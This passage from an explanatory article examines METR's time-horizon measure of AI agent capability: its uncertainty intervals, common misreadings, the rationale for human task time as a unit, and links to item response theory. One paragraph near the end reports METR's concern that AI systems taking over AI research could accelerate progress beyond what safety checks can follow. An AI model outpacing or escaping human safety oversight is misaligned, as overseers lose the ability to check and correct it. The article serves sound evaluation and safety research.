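This produces wide intervals. For the made-up agent with three tasks, the horizon drops from five hours back to two whenever the draw leaves out the two-hour task but includes the other two. METR also learns less about an agent from 16 crossword puzzles than from 16 unrelated tasks. Drawing every task independently, instead of drawing whole families, would treat the two sets as equally informative and make the interval too narrow.

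Intervals are widest for agents near the top of the suite, because few tasks are long enough to show where their success rate falls. On TH1.0, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. On TH1.1, which has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, it was 2.3 times. The author's note accepts the older interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as stated and says the true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

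The interval shows roughly how far the horizon might move if METR built another suite of the same size from the same kinds of task. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty. But the bootstrap keeps each task's human time fixed and always fits the same type of curve, so the interval doesn't include errors in the human times or in the choice of curve. For the long tasks, METR relies mostly on estimates of human time, and a typical estimate may be off by a factor of two or more. The interval also doesn't measure how the agent would perform at other kinds of work.

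Comparisons between agents are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, because changing the tasks tends to raise or lower all the horizons together. When METR removed seven tasks it suspected were broken, the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28 percent. Even so, according to the author's note, there is little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was 18 percent longer than GPT-5's.

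## Common misreadings of the figure

METR first presented its metric as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", but most people now use only the last two words, which are misleading. "Time" sounds like the time the agent spends working, and "horizon" suggests that the agent can complete every shorter task. A figure in hours also looks like something a manager could add up or compare with a payroll. MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. METR's staff agree that people read too much into the chart, and one of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review so in a remark quoted by Thompson (2026) in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*.

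METR has responded in the FAQ on its time horizon page and in a January 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors.

### How long an agent can work unattended

The New York Times article says people really wanted to know how long agents "could work before getting stuck", and it mistakenly presents METR's chart as an attempt to find out. METR rejects this reading in its FAQ, which says the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it.

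Agents usually finish much sooner than a person would. METR says this is mainly because they take fewer steps. They can often write a piece of code in one go where a person would write, test and revise it, and they have less to look up. Many also write code faster.

Kwa, writing for METR, describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate. If a company announces that its agent ran for 30 hours, that does not mean the agent has a 30-hour horizon. The agent may have spent that time on a job that a person would have finished in an afternoon, or on one that it never finished.

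### A thousand one-hour problems

"Serial" means that the steps have to come one after another. An agent's hours don't add up the way hours of labour normally do. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, or a search for one fact in a 10-million-word text as a long task, because many copies of a model could divide up the work.

An agent that clears a backlog of small bugs overnight may save a company hundreds of hours, but that isn't evidence that it could finish a single project of that length. Suppose an agent solves 90 percent of one-hour problems. If a batch of a thousand counted as one task, the agent would almost never pass, because it would have to solve every problem. If it earned credit for each problem instead, it would be credited with about 900 hours of work. Both results follow from the same 90 percent success rate and add no information about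 the agent.

METR's definition leaves some cases unclear. It excludes work that people can *trivially* split, but nearly all long projects can be split somehow, as Ngo pointed out when he proposed t-AGI. Debugging a complex system clearly counts as one task. Summarising a 10,000-page book is harder to classify, because different people could summarise the chapters, but somebody would still have to work out which threads run through the whole book.

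### Any two-hour job

This misreading comes from leaving out the word "software", not from the measure's name. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts applied the paper's findings to tasks in general, although the paper did not. He thought this especially unwise because companies had probably been producing extra training data aimed at software benchmarks. Such data is harder to produce in fields where a program cannot check the answers.

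METR has since measured horizons in other fields, where they are also growing exponentially but from very different levels. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have one of one to three minutes for this kind of computer use. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

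Even within software, longer tasks are not always harder for agents. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours it takes, but prices did not correlate with the models' success rates. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. If success does not fall as jobs get longer, a time horizon for those jobs means very little.

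AI agents' performance also varies within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). For its update of the same week, METR asked models to design AI evaluations. Its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

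### An even chance on every task

METR says a 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks falls somewhere between two extremes: an even chance of passing every task, and always passing half the tasks while always failing the other half. It gives figures for GPT-5, whose horizon on TH1.0 was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

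If each run were a coin toss, all the runs on a task would come out the same way for just 3 percent of tasks, even with only six runs per task. GPT-5's runs all came out the same way on about two thirds of tasks.

This matters to anyone who plans to rerun an agent after a failure. If each attempt were a coin toss, five attempts would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, most of the tasks it always fails would stay unsolved, so even many attempts would not raise the share of solved tasks much above two thirds. A user who gives the agent the same kind of task every day may see it succeed nearly always or almost never. The horizon is an average over METR's mix of tasks, and which third a task belongs to cannot be determined from its length.

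### A day of an employee's work

Faisal's headline for METR's November 2026 results was "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work". An employer could easily take this to mean everything an employee does between Monday and Friday. The Star reports that some chief executives have radically changed their strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and adds that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. Thompson's list of myths about the chart begins with the idea that it measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

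METR times people who are new to a project, so a one-week time horizon refers to a week of a newcomer's work. Real work usually draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. METR therefore thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job.

A fault in a payment system might take a newcomer eight hours to fix, mostly because they first have to learn how the system works, while the engineer who built it needs one hour. METR would rate this as an eight-hour task. An agent that fixes the fault saves eight hours of work for a company that would have hired a freelancer new to the system, but only one hour for a company that employs the engineer.

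The other problem is that jobs contain a lot of work unlike METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when they were scored on the overall quality of their work instead of by a program. The writer Benjamin Todd uses the example of getting a shelf installed. Besides putting up the shelf, somebody has to decide where it should go, pick a design that suits the room, find a contractor, agree on a price and check the work afterwards.

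The comparison with a job is even vaguer at longer horizons, because most work that takes people months involves colleagues. According to Kwa, a three-year horizon might mean that the AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. Kwa said there was no right answer, because none of METR's tasks as of January 2026 involved a back-and-forth with a person.

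OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, according to Udinmwen. The length at which agents succeed half the time therefore seems to be a few hours at most on those tasks, compared with about a week on METR's newest suite. Part of the difference may come from researchers' familiarity with the context, since a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take a newcomer much longer.

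### The precision of a single figure

A time horizon is an estimate, but a figure like "2 hours 17 minutes" looks like an exact measurement. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR discouraged that impression by giving the range first, 75 to 350 minutes, with the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets.

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 differed within the same month. In mid-March 2026, Thompson wrote that METR had found Anthropic's latest model able to complete tasks of more than 14 hours. Twelve days earlier, Cotra had given a figure of about 12 hours, but did not take it literally. Thompson's figure apparently predates the March 2026 correction to the curve fitting, which METR (2026) describes in its review of modelling choices. The two-hour difference is very small compared with the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

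The published intervals are also slightly too narrow. ErnestScribbler found that they widen by 14 percent when the calculation includes uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times would have a larger effect. If METR's times were all too long or all too short, by about as much as one skilled person's time differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

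METR's choice of baseliners could cause an error of this kind. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. If METR had timed those engineers instead, every horizon would be shorter, even though the agents would be the same.

According to The Star, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longer time horizon. A lead of 10 or 20 percent means very little.

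### Figures from different suites

When METR replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, but Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only 11 percent, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20. How far ahead Claude Opus 4.5 appears to be therefore depends on where the two figures come from:

| GPT-5 figure from | Claude Opus 4.5 figure from | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon relative to GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
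| TH1.0 | TH1.0 | 2.1 times |
| TH1.1 | TH1.1 | 1.5 times |
| TH1.0 | TH1.1 | 2.3 times |
| TH1.1 | TH1.0 | 1.35 times |

The last two rows are not valid comparisons, but anyone who collects figures from old news stories can end up making them. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's work week on TH2 with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours on TH1.1 has the same flaw, because the result mixes progress in the models with the change of suite. Since the correction of March 2026, it also matters when METR calculated a figure. The safest approach is to take both numbers from the same list on METR's page. (The top of that list is not necessarily the most capable model available, since METR does not test everything. In May 2026 it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.)

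Naam finds that, at 80 percent success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The longer horizons are estimates converted from the models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than measurements by METR. The companies also used their own tasks. A gap this large is still good evidence that results on METR's tasks do not carry over directly to work inside an AI company, but dividing a METR horizon by 33 would not give a reliable horizon for that work.

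### What is safe to delegate

The Star describes the trend as a doubling in the length of task that an agent could "complete reliably". But the horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, which is not reliable in any ordinary sense. Agents are not much more reliable on tasks somewhat shorter than the horizon. On GPT-5's curve, the model still fails almost a third of the time on tasks of just under an hour.

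Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. GPT-5's curve shows a 98 percent success rate for tasks of a little over a minute. That figure is only illustrative, because METR has too little data to measure success rates that high.

For other tasks, a 50 percent success rate is enough if the results are quick to check. Suppose a job takes a person two hours and the agent has an even chance of success. If checking the result takes ten minutes, and the person does the job themselves whenever the agent has failed, they spend an average of 70 minutes, which is well under two hours. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is two and a half hours, and they would have done better without the agent. The time horizon is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether using the agent saves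 time.

Automatic tests may also overstate how useful an agent's work is to a user. In March 2026, METR looked at code changes by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them, according to METR's *Notes*, a collection of its rougher research updates. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback or a better setup.

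The 80 percent horizon is a more cautious guide, but it is still an average over METR's tasks. Naam's ratios imply that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time on the company's own work only for tasks of about 12 minutes. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long even on METR's own tasks, because they describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length and many tasks are harder. That correction may be too large, because METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks together, so the unusually hard ones already flatten the curve and shorten the 80 percent horizon.

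Readers also mistake a doubling of the horizon for a doubling of usefulness. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described METR's trend as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Kwa warns that even an agent that needs help half as often may not halve the human work, because its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

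METR's productivity studies show much smaller changes than its time horizons do. The Star reports that in a randomised trial published in 2025, developers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they were 19 percent slower. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper. Kwa writes that to convert a horizon into a speed-up, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code themselves. They would have to get those times from records of people at work, such as screen recordings.

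## The case for human time as the unit of AI capability

METR could have avoided most of these misreadings by publishing an ordinary test score, such as "62 percent of tasks solved", which readers wouldn't mistake for a number of hours. The case for human time starts from two problems with such a score. It means little to anyone who doesn't know the test, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly every task.

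### The trouble with percentages

For years the standard test of language models was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise in scores from 32.4 percent for GPT-2, when random guessing gets 25 percent, to 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. That left little room for improvement, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors and a legitimate score can't go much above 93 percent. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88 and 93 percent, where the differences may be noise, and companies have stopped reporting the score.

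MMLU's lead author helped create a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in early 2025. The best model scored 13.4 percent at first, and by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7 percent, almost exactly what GPT-3 had scored on MMLU six years earlier. Gemini 3.1 is far more capable than GPT-3, but a reader can't tell that from the two percentages without knowing that Humanity's Last Exam is harder. As Lee notes, it is difficult to say how much harder.

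Low scores on a new test can also make models look further behind people than they are. Kwa and colleagues point out that the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were filtered against the best models of the day, which removed questions those models could answer. A model's low score at launch is therefore partly a result of the filtering. METR tried to avoid this by writing the SWAA tasks before running any model on them, and most HCAST tasks are meant to be realistic rather than as hard as possible. Its suites still involve some selection, though. Kwa acknowledged in his January 2026 note for METR that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two.

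### Equal scores, different horizons

The 2025 paper contains another pair of equal scores, this time on tasks with known human times. GPT-3 passed 65 percent of the SWAA tasks, and o3 passed 65 percent of the HCAST tasks. GPT-3 passed almost none of the HCAST tasks, the shortest of which take people about a minute, so its horizon must be under a minute, while o3's is 110 minutes.

The success curve shows how to convert a percentage in general. Suppose one agent solves 60 percent of a test on which every task takes people five minutes, and another solves 60 percent of a test on which every task takes four hours. A single task length doesn't reveal the slope, so assume that both agents have GPT-5's slope of 0.83. The horizon is then

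$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} = t \times 1.5^{1/0.83} \approx 1.63\,t$$

where $t$ is the human time of the tasks and $p$ is the success rate. The first agent's horizon is about eight minutes and the second's about six and a half hours.

Conversely, the same agent can get very different percentages on different tests. The table shows some of the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report, with the horizons they calculated on TH1.0. A dash means they give no score.

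| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | – | – | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 97% | 30% | 2% | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 99% | 46% | 11% | 29 minutes |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% | 39 minutes |
| o3 | – | 65% | 40% | 110 minutes |

SWAA cannot distinguish the later models from one another, and GPT-4 barely scores on RE-Bench. The time horizon covers the whole range of models with a single measure. That measure doesn't show how models differ on particular benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did better than o1 on RE-Bench but has a shorter horizon.

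Other organisations' tests can be put on the same scale if somebody measures how long people take to answer the questions. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for several fields, in some cases using only a model's overall percentage score and the lengths of the tasks. On METR's own suite, estimates from this shortcut were usually within 25 percent of those from the full method, and always within a factor of two. METR warns that the errors get large when an agent's horizon is far from the typical length of the test's tasks.

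Any mistakes in the human times also carry over into the converted figure. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues relied on annotators' estimates. The annotators put the easiest bugs at under 15 minutes, which Kwa and colleagues converted to 3.9 minutes each. When baseliners fixed four of these bugs, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The weaker models' horizons were therefore far too low, because those models solve mostly easy bugs. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizons were 51 and 39 minutes. This made progress look too fast, with a doubling time of about 70 days instead of 143.

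Measuring accurately how long tasks take people is a lot of work. The original suite took more than 800 human baseline attempts, which lasted 2,529 hours in total, whereas an ordinary benchmark needs only an answer key.

### Why time and not another kind of difficulty

In an interview with Rein, AXRP host Daniel Filan suggested other ways to rate a task's difficulty. People could score it from 1 to 10, or METR could count how many people fail it. Rein replied that both measures would mostly track expertise, which existing tests already cover. By 2025, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, yet they often failed at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. An expertise scale would rate the olympiad problems as much harder than the chores.

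Rein wants to remove the effect of expertise by timing people who already have it. He thinks the resulting time is a closer measure of the number of actions a task requires, and so of agency, the ability to carry a job through. METR has also looked at the number of actions directly, but found it hard to get good insights from it.

Filan objected that some tasks take equally long but are not equally hard. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for those who know how, but far fewer people can do the second. Human time does not reflect this difference. Leaving it out makes sense if models acquire knowledge easily and struggle with long sequences of steps, but less sense for tasks where the knowledge is the hard part. METR's suite has some of these, such as breaking a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting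 data. Rein described that task as more "expertise-heavy" than heavy on serial actions.

Filan also asked about using the market price of a task, which would combine time and expertise. Rein answered with an example from the 1940s, when people did long calculations for a living. Someone judging by the price of multiplying ten-digit numbers would have expected machines to take a very long time to catch up, but computers were soon very good at it. The example also counts against human time, because multiplying such numbers by hand is slow. Any scale based on human effort can mislead where machines have different strengths. Rein said METR had definitely not tried every alternative. Whether human time works better than the others therefore depends on how well it predicts agents' failures.

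Human time is a fairly objective measure. People disagree about how messy a task is, and one of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because they all come with a scoring program. There is much less room to disagree about whether a skilled person finished a task in 50 minutes.

Cotra suggests that time may capture something intrinsic about tasks of around an hour because, like METR's debugging example, they are nearly impossible to split among several people. Cotra doubts that this holds for projects that take many weeks, which teams routinely split up.

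### What the unit offers

METR wanted a figure that would mean something outside the test. Cotra calls its approach "the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive". Fithian disputes how METR draws its curves, but he calls the use of an external scale the key idea of the chart and compares it to the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading ability. He also credits the chart with helping to inspire campaigns by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Senator Bernie Sanders and others to slow AI development.

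A single scale also makes it possible to compare systems that no ordinary test could separate. Lee divides GPT-5's three hours by GPT-2's two seconds and calls GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder". Lee's quotation marks are needed because METR's measurements show only that the tasks are 5,400 times longer.

For forecasting, the exact horizons matter less than their rate of growth. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was eight doublings short of a working month. At one doubling every 218 days, an AI with a one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, that AI would arrive one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If instead the doubling time were twice as long, it would arrive 4.8 years later.

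The last reason, and the most important for METR, is risk. Rein said METR worries most about AI systems taking over AI research, which could speed up progress so much that safety checks no longer keep up. That risk depends partly on how large a project an agent can carry out alone. As a rule of thumb, Rein said he would be much more concerned at a horizon of 40 hours, when delegating weeks of work might become practical. He said he had become less sure of this threshold after METR's productivity trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. An agent that could do a month's work might learn its way around a company as a new employee does, and then take on jobs that require inside knowledge.

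The 2025 paper also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. In November 2026, when the best reported horizon was about a work week, METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. This fits the prediction only loosely, because the work-week horizon is for an OpenAI model and "substantial" could describe many outcomes.

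### Why the 50 percent level

METR uses the 50 percent success level because it can be estimated most precisely from a given number of tasks, even though hardly anyone wants an agent that fails half the time.

The success curve is steepest at a 50 percent success rate when task length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. On GPT-5's curve, going from a 50 to a 49 percent success rate lengthens the task by 5 percent, while going from 99 to 98 percent more than doubles its length. A one-point error in the measured success rate therefore barely changes the 50 percent horizon but makes the 99 percent horizon unreliable.

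There is a partly offsetting effect, because success rates near 100 percent vary less by chance. To see which effect wins, suppose METR has $n$ tasks with lengths close to the horizon it wants to measure, and counts each as one independent pass or fail. The observed success rate will typically miss the true rate $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The steepness of the curve, measured against $\ln t$, is $\beta p(1-p)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the typical error in the logarithm of the horizon:

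$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{\beta\,p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

The error in an estimated horizon is smallest when the success rate $p$ that defines it is 1/2, because $p(1-p)$ is largest there. With 50 tasks and a slope of 0.83, the estimate would typically be off by a factor of 1.4 at the 50 percent level, 1.5 at 80 percent and more than 5 at 99 percent. Estimating the 99 percent horizon as precisely as the 50 percent horizon would take 25 times as many tasks.

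Broken tasks make the difference even larger. If 2 percent of tasks at every length are impossible to pass, the 50 percent horizon read off GPT-5's curve falls by about 5 percent and the 80 percent horizon by about 12 percent. No agent could then reach 99 percent at any length, so, as Kwa notes, every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would also require very short tasks, which METR says are harder to design and time.

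The choice of success rate makes little difference to the trend. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the 50 percent horizon and 204 days for the 80 percent horizon. METR expects the same at higher success rates, though it has no data to check this.

### What the case assumes

The argument for human time depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
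| Success falls steadily as human time rises | Does human time predict which tasks agents fail? |
| The fall is a straight line when the logarithm of the odds is plotted against the logarithm of human time | The view that the horizon is a test-theory ability score |
| The tasks stand for a wider range of work | The view that the figure does not measure capability |
| The human times are accurate | Does the measure still work for the most capable agents? |
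| A pass or fail captures success | Should another summary number be used? |

If an agent's success rate didn't fall steadily as tasks got longer, there might be no single horizon. For example, an agent that did better at two-hour tasks than at 30-minute ones could cross 50 percent at several lengths. Fithian therefore includes this steady fall in the formal definition. The success rate has to fall only on average, so individual long tasks can still be easy.

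The straight line is a stronger assumption. The horizon can exist without it, but the idea that equal ratios between horizons mean equal progress depends on it. With a slope of 0.83, making a task ten times as long always divides the odds of success by 6.8. An agent with a three-minute horizon would pass 13 percent of 30-minute tasks, and an agent with a 30-minute horizon would pass 13 percent of five-hour tasks. If Fithian is right that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, the steady doubling on METR's chart is still real, but it describes task length and not necessarily growth in ability.

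METR has tried to measure how far its tasks are from ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real jobs messy, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone, and scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task by how many it had. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They defend their measure by pointing out that progress was equally fast on the messier tasks. Among tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. But even the messier half is much tidier than a research project, so this result is only modest support for extending the trend to such projects.

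How long a task takes depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues took several issues from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both maintainers and outside baseliners on them. The baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a baseliner 93. The three models tested on it almost always failed, which is more consistent with a 93-minute task than a five-minute one. In this small sample, the baseliners' times predicted the models' results much better than the maintainers' times did, which supports METR's practice of timing newcomers.

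The same experiment is relevant to the pass-or-fail assumption, because no program scored the solutions to the repository issues. Reviewers graded each one from 0 to 1 by how much work it needed before the team could use it. Maintainers' grades agreed closely, with correlations of 88 to 91 percent, while contractors' grades correlated at only 50 to 60 percent. So people can judge work that a program cannot, at least when they know the project well. Lee expects judging to get harder as tasks grow to weeks or months, since people often disagree about whether a long project went well even when humans did the work.

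## The view that the horizon is a test-theory ability score

A student who gets 60 percent on a hard exam may be better at mathematics than one who gets 80 percent on an easy exam. Exam boards faced this problem with percentages long before METR did. Item response theory addresses it by estimating a student's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge it as an inspiration for their method. Some statisticians go further and treat the time horizon itself as an ability score, expressed in minutes only for convenience.

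### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Suppose 200 students each answer 50 questions. The simplest model in item response theory, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives every student one number for ability, $\theta$, and every question one number for difficulty, $b$. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$p = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic function that METR uses. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7, so the chance rises to 73 percent when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit and 88 percent when it exceeds it by two. The units are called logits because the difference between ability and difficulty equals the logarithm of the odds.

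The statistician doesn't need to know the difficulties in advance. Suppose Ann has a 50 percent chance on one question and a 27 percent chance on a second, while Ben has 73 and 50 percent. Ben's odds are 2.7 times Ann's on both questions, so he is one unit more able. Both students' odds are 2.7 times lower on the second question, so it is one unit harder. In a real exam each student answers each question only once, so the statistician looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the table of right and wrong answers most probable. This calculation takes difficulty into account, so students who happened to get harder questions aren't penalized.

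A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each question a discrimination, $a$, as well:

$$p = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Discrimination, written $a$, measures how well a question separates strong students from weak ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 post by Jonas Moss, uses a question that asks for a simple proof as an example of high discrimination, since sufficiently strong students can write the proof and weak ones cannot. A badly worded question that strong students get wrong nearly as often as weak ones has low discrimination. When $a = 0$, the answers contain no information about ability.

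A three-parameter version adds a parameter for lucky guesses. METR leaves this parameter out, although an agent picking at random can get some of the multiple-choice SWAA tasks right a quarter of the time. Kwa and colleagues say the omission affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

AI evaluators now use these methods widely. Epoch AI uses them to combine many benchmarks into its index of capabilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied them to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to score a model, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 percent.

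### METR's formula as an exam

METR's formula for the chance that an agent passes a task is $p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$, and each part of it has a counterpart in the two-parameter model:

| Exam | METR |
|---|---|
| Student | Agent |
| Question | Task |
| Ability, $\theta$ | Logarithm of the 50 percent horizon, $\log h$ |
| Difficulty, $b$ | Logarithm of human time, $\log t$ |
| Discrimination, $a$, one for each question | Slope, $\beta$, one for each agent |

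An exam statistician estimates each question's difficulty from the students' answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, before any agent has tried it. Kwa and colleagues point out that this is simpler. When difficulties are estimated from results, one agent's results can change a task's estimated difficulty and therefore the scores of all the other agents.

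Fixed difficulties also let METR use tasks that no agent has solved. If every agent fails a task, the difficulty learned from their results could be almost anything above the level of the best agent. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, had to drop such tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, for this reason. METR can rate an unsolved task at 30 hours, but it gives up the standard tools for choosing the most informative tasks, like those that let Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use only ten questions.

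METR's formula also differs from the two-parameter model by giving a slope to each agent instead of each task. Kwa and colleagues chose this partly because they had many more tasks than agents. With 228 tasks and 26 agents, the two-parameter model has 482 numbers to estimate, compared with 52 for METR's formula.

But an agent's slope differs in meaning from a question's discrimination. In the Rasch model, the more able student has the better chance on every question, whereas the success curves of agents with different slopes can cross. On TH1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50 percent horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4 hours 49 minutes against 2 hours 42 minutes) but a shorter 80 percent horizon (27 minutes against 32). Their fitted curves cross at about 45 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the higher predicted chance of success on shorter tasks. Which agent is more able therefore depends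 on the length of the task, so "ability" is no longer a single number.

Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, gave all agents the same slope. The shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, so much of the difference between the agents' slopes is probably noise. With a shared slope, METR's formula becomes a Rasch model in which the difficulty of a task is $\beta \log t$.

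The slope also shows how closely success depends on the time a task takes humans. When METR extended its measure to other fields, it excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. METR calculates an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling on the original suite, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

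### How the scale gets its unit

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty in a Rasch model leaves its predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. In the two-parameter model, doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. An ability of 1.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and Moss remarks that it is also unclear what a gain of 0.1 would mean.

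Setting difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time removes this freedom. Ability is on the same scale as difficulty, so it is also the logarithm of a time, and exponentiating it gives a number of minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian trace the basic idea to the Lexile Framework, which American schools use to match children with books. It rates a text by the length of its sentences and how common its words are. A reader's score is the level of text at which they can expect to understand about three quarters of what they read. The score has a practical meaning because it refers to real books. METR's version rates tasks by how long they take humans, and an agent's score is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

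Nguyen and Fithian call the general method capability anchoring. A researcher first estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the agents' results alone, then works out how difficulty depends on an outside label, such as the time a human needs for the task. An agent's anchored score is the label value at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. Nguyen and Fithian suspect that a label other than time may work better for robots.

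Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of METR's 170 original tasks, along with tasks from other benchmarks, using only the results of AI models. They then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, which accounted for 81 percent of the variation. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks 2.26 times as long. They used the line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed, and found that horizons doubled about every six months.

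This is good evidence that human time is a sensible label overall, since the difficulties came only from AI results and could have been unrelated to it. It is weaker evidence about any particular range of lengths. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings, and a straight line can fit that whole range well while being badly wrong over three or four of them. (The agreement with METR's doubling time is also not fully independent, because Liu and colleagues take their minutes from METR's tasks.)

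### Equally long tasks that are not equally hard

METR's formula uses human time as the measure of difficulty, so it treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard, even though an agent may find some harder than others. An agent that always passes one of two one-hour tasks and always fails the other therefore gets the same horizon as an agent with an even chance on both. Item response theory would normally account for the first agent's results by giving the two tasks different difficulties.

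Repeated runs show which of these cases is closer to the truth. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. In this example, that chance, averaged over the two tasks, is 25 percent for the agent with even chances on each task and 50 percent for the agent that always passes one and never the other.

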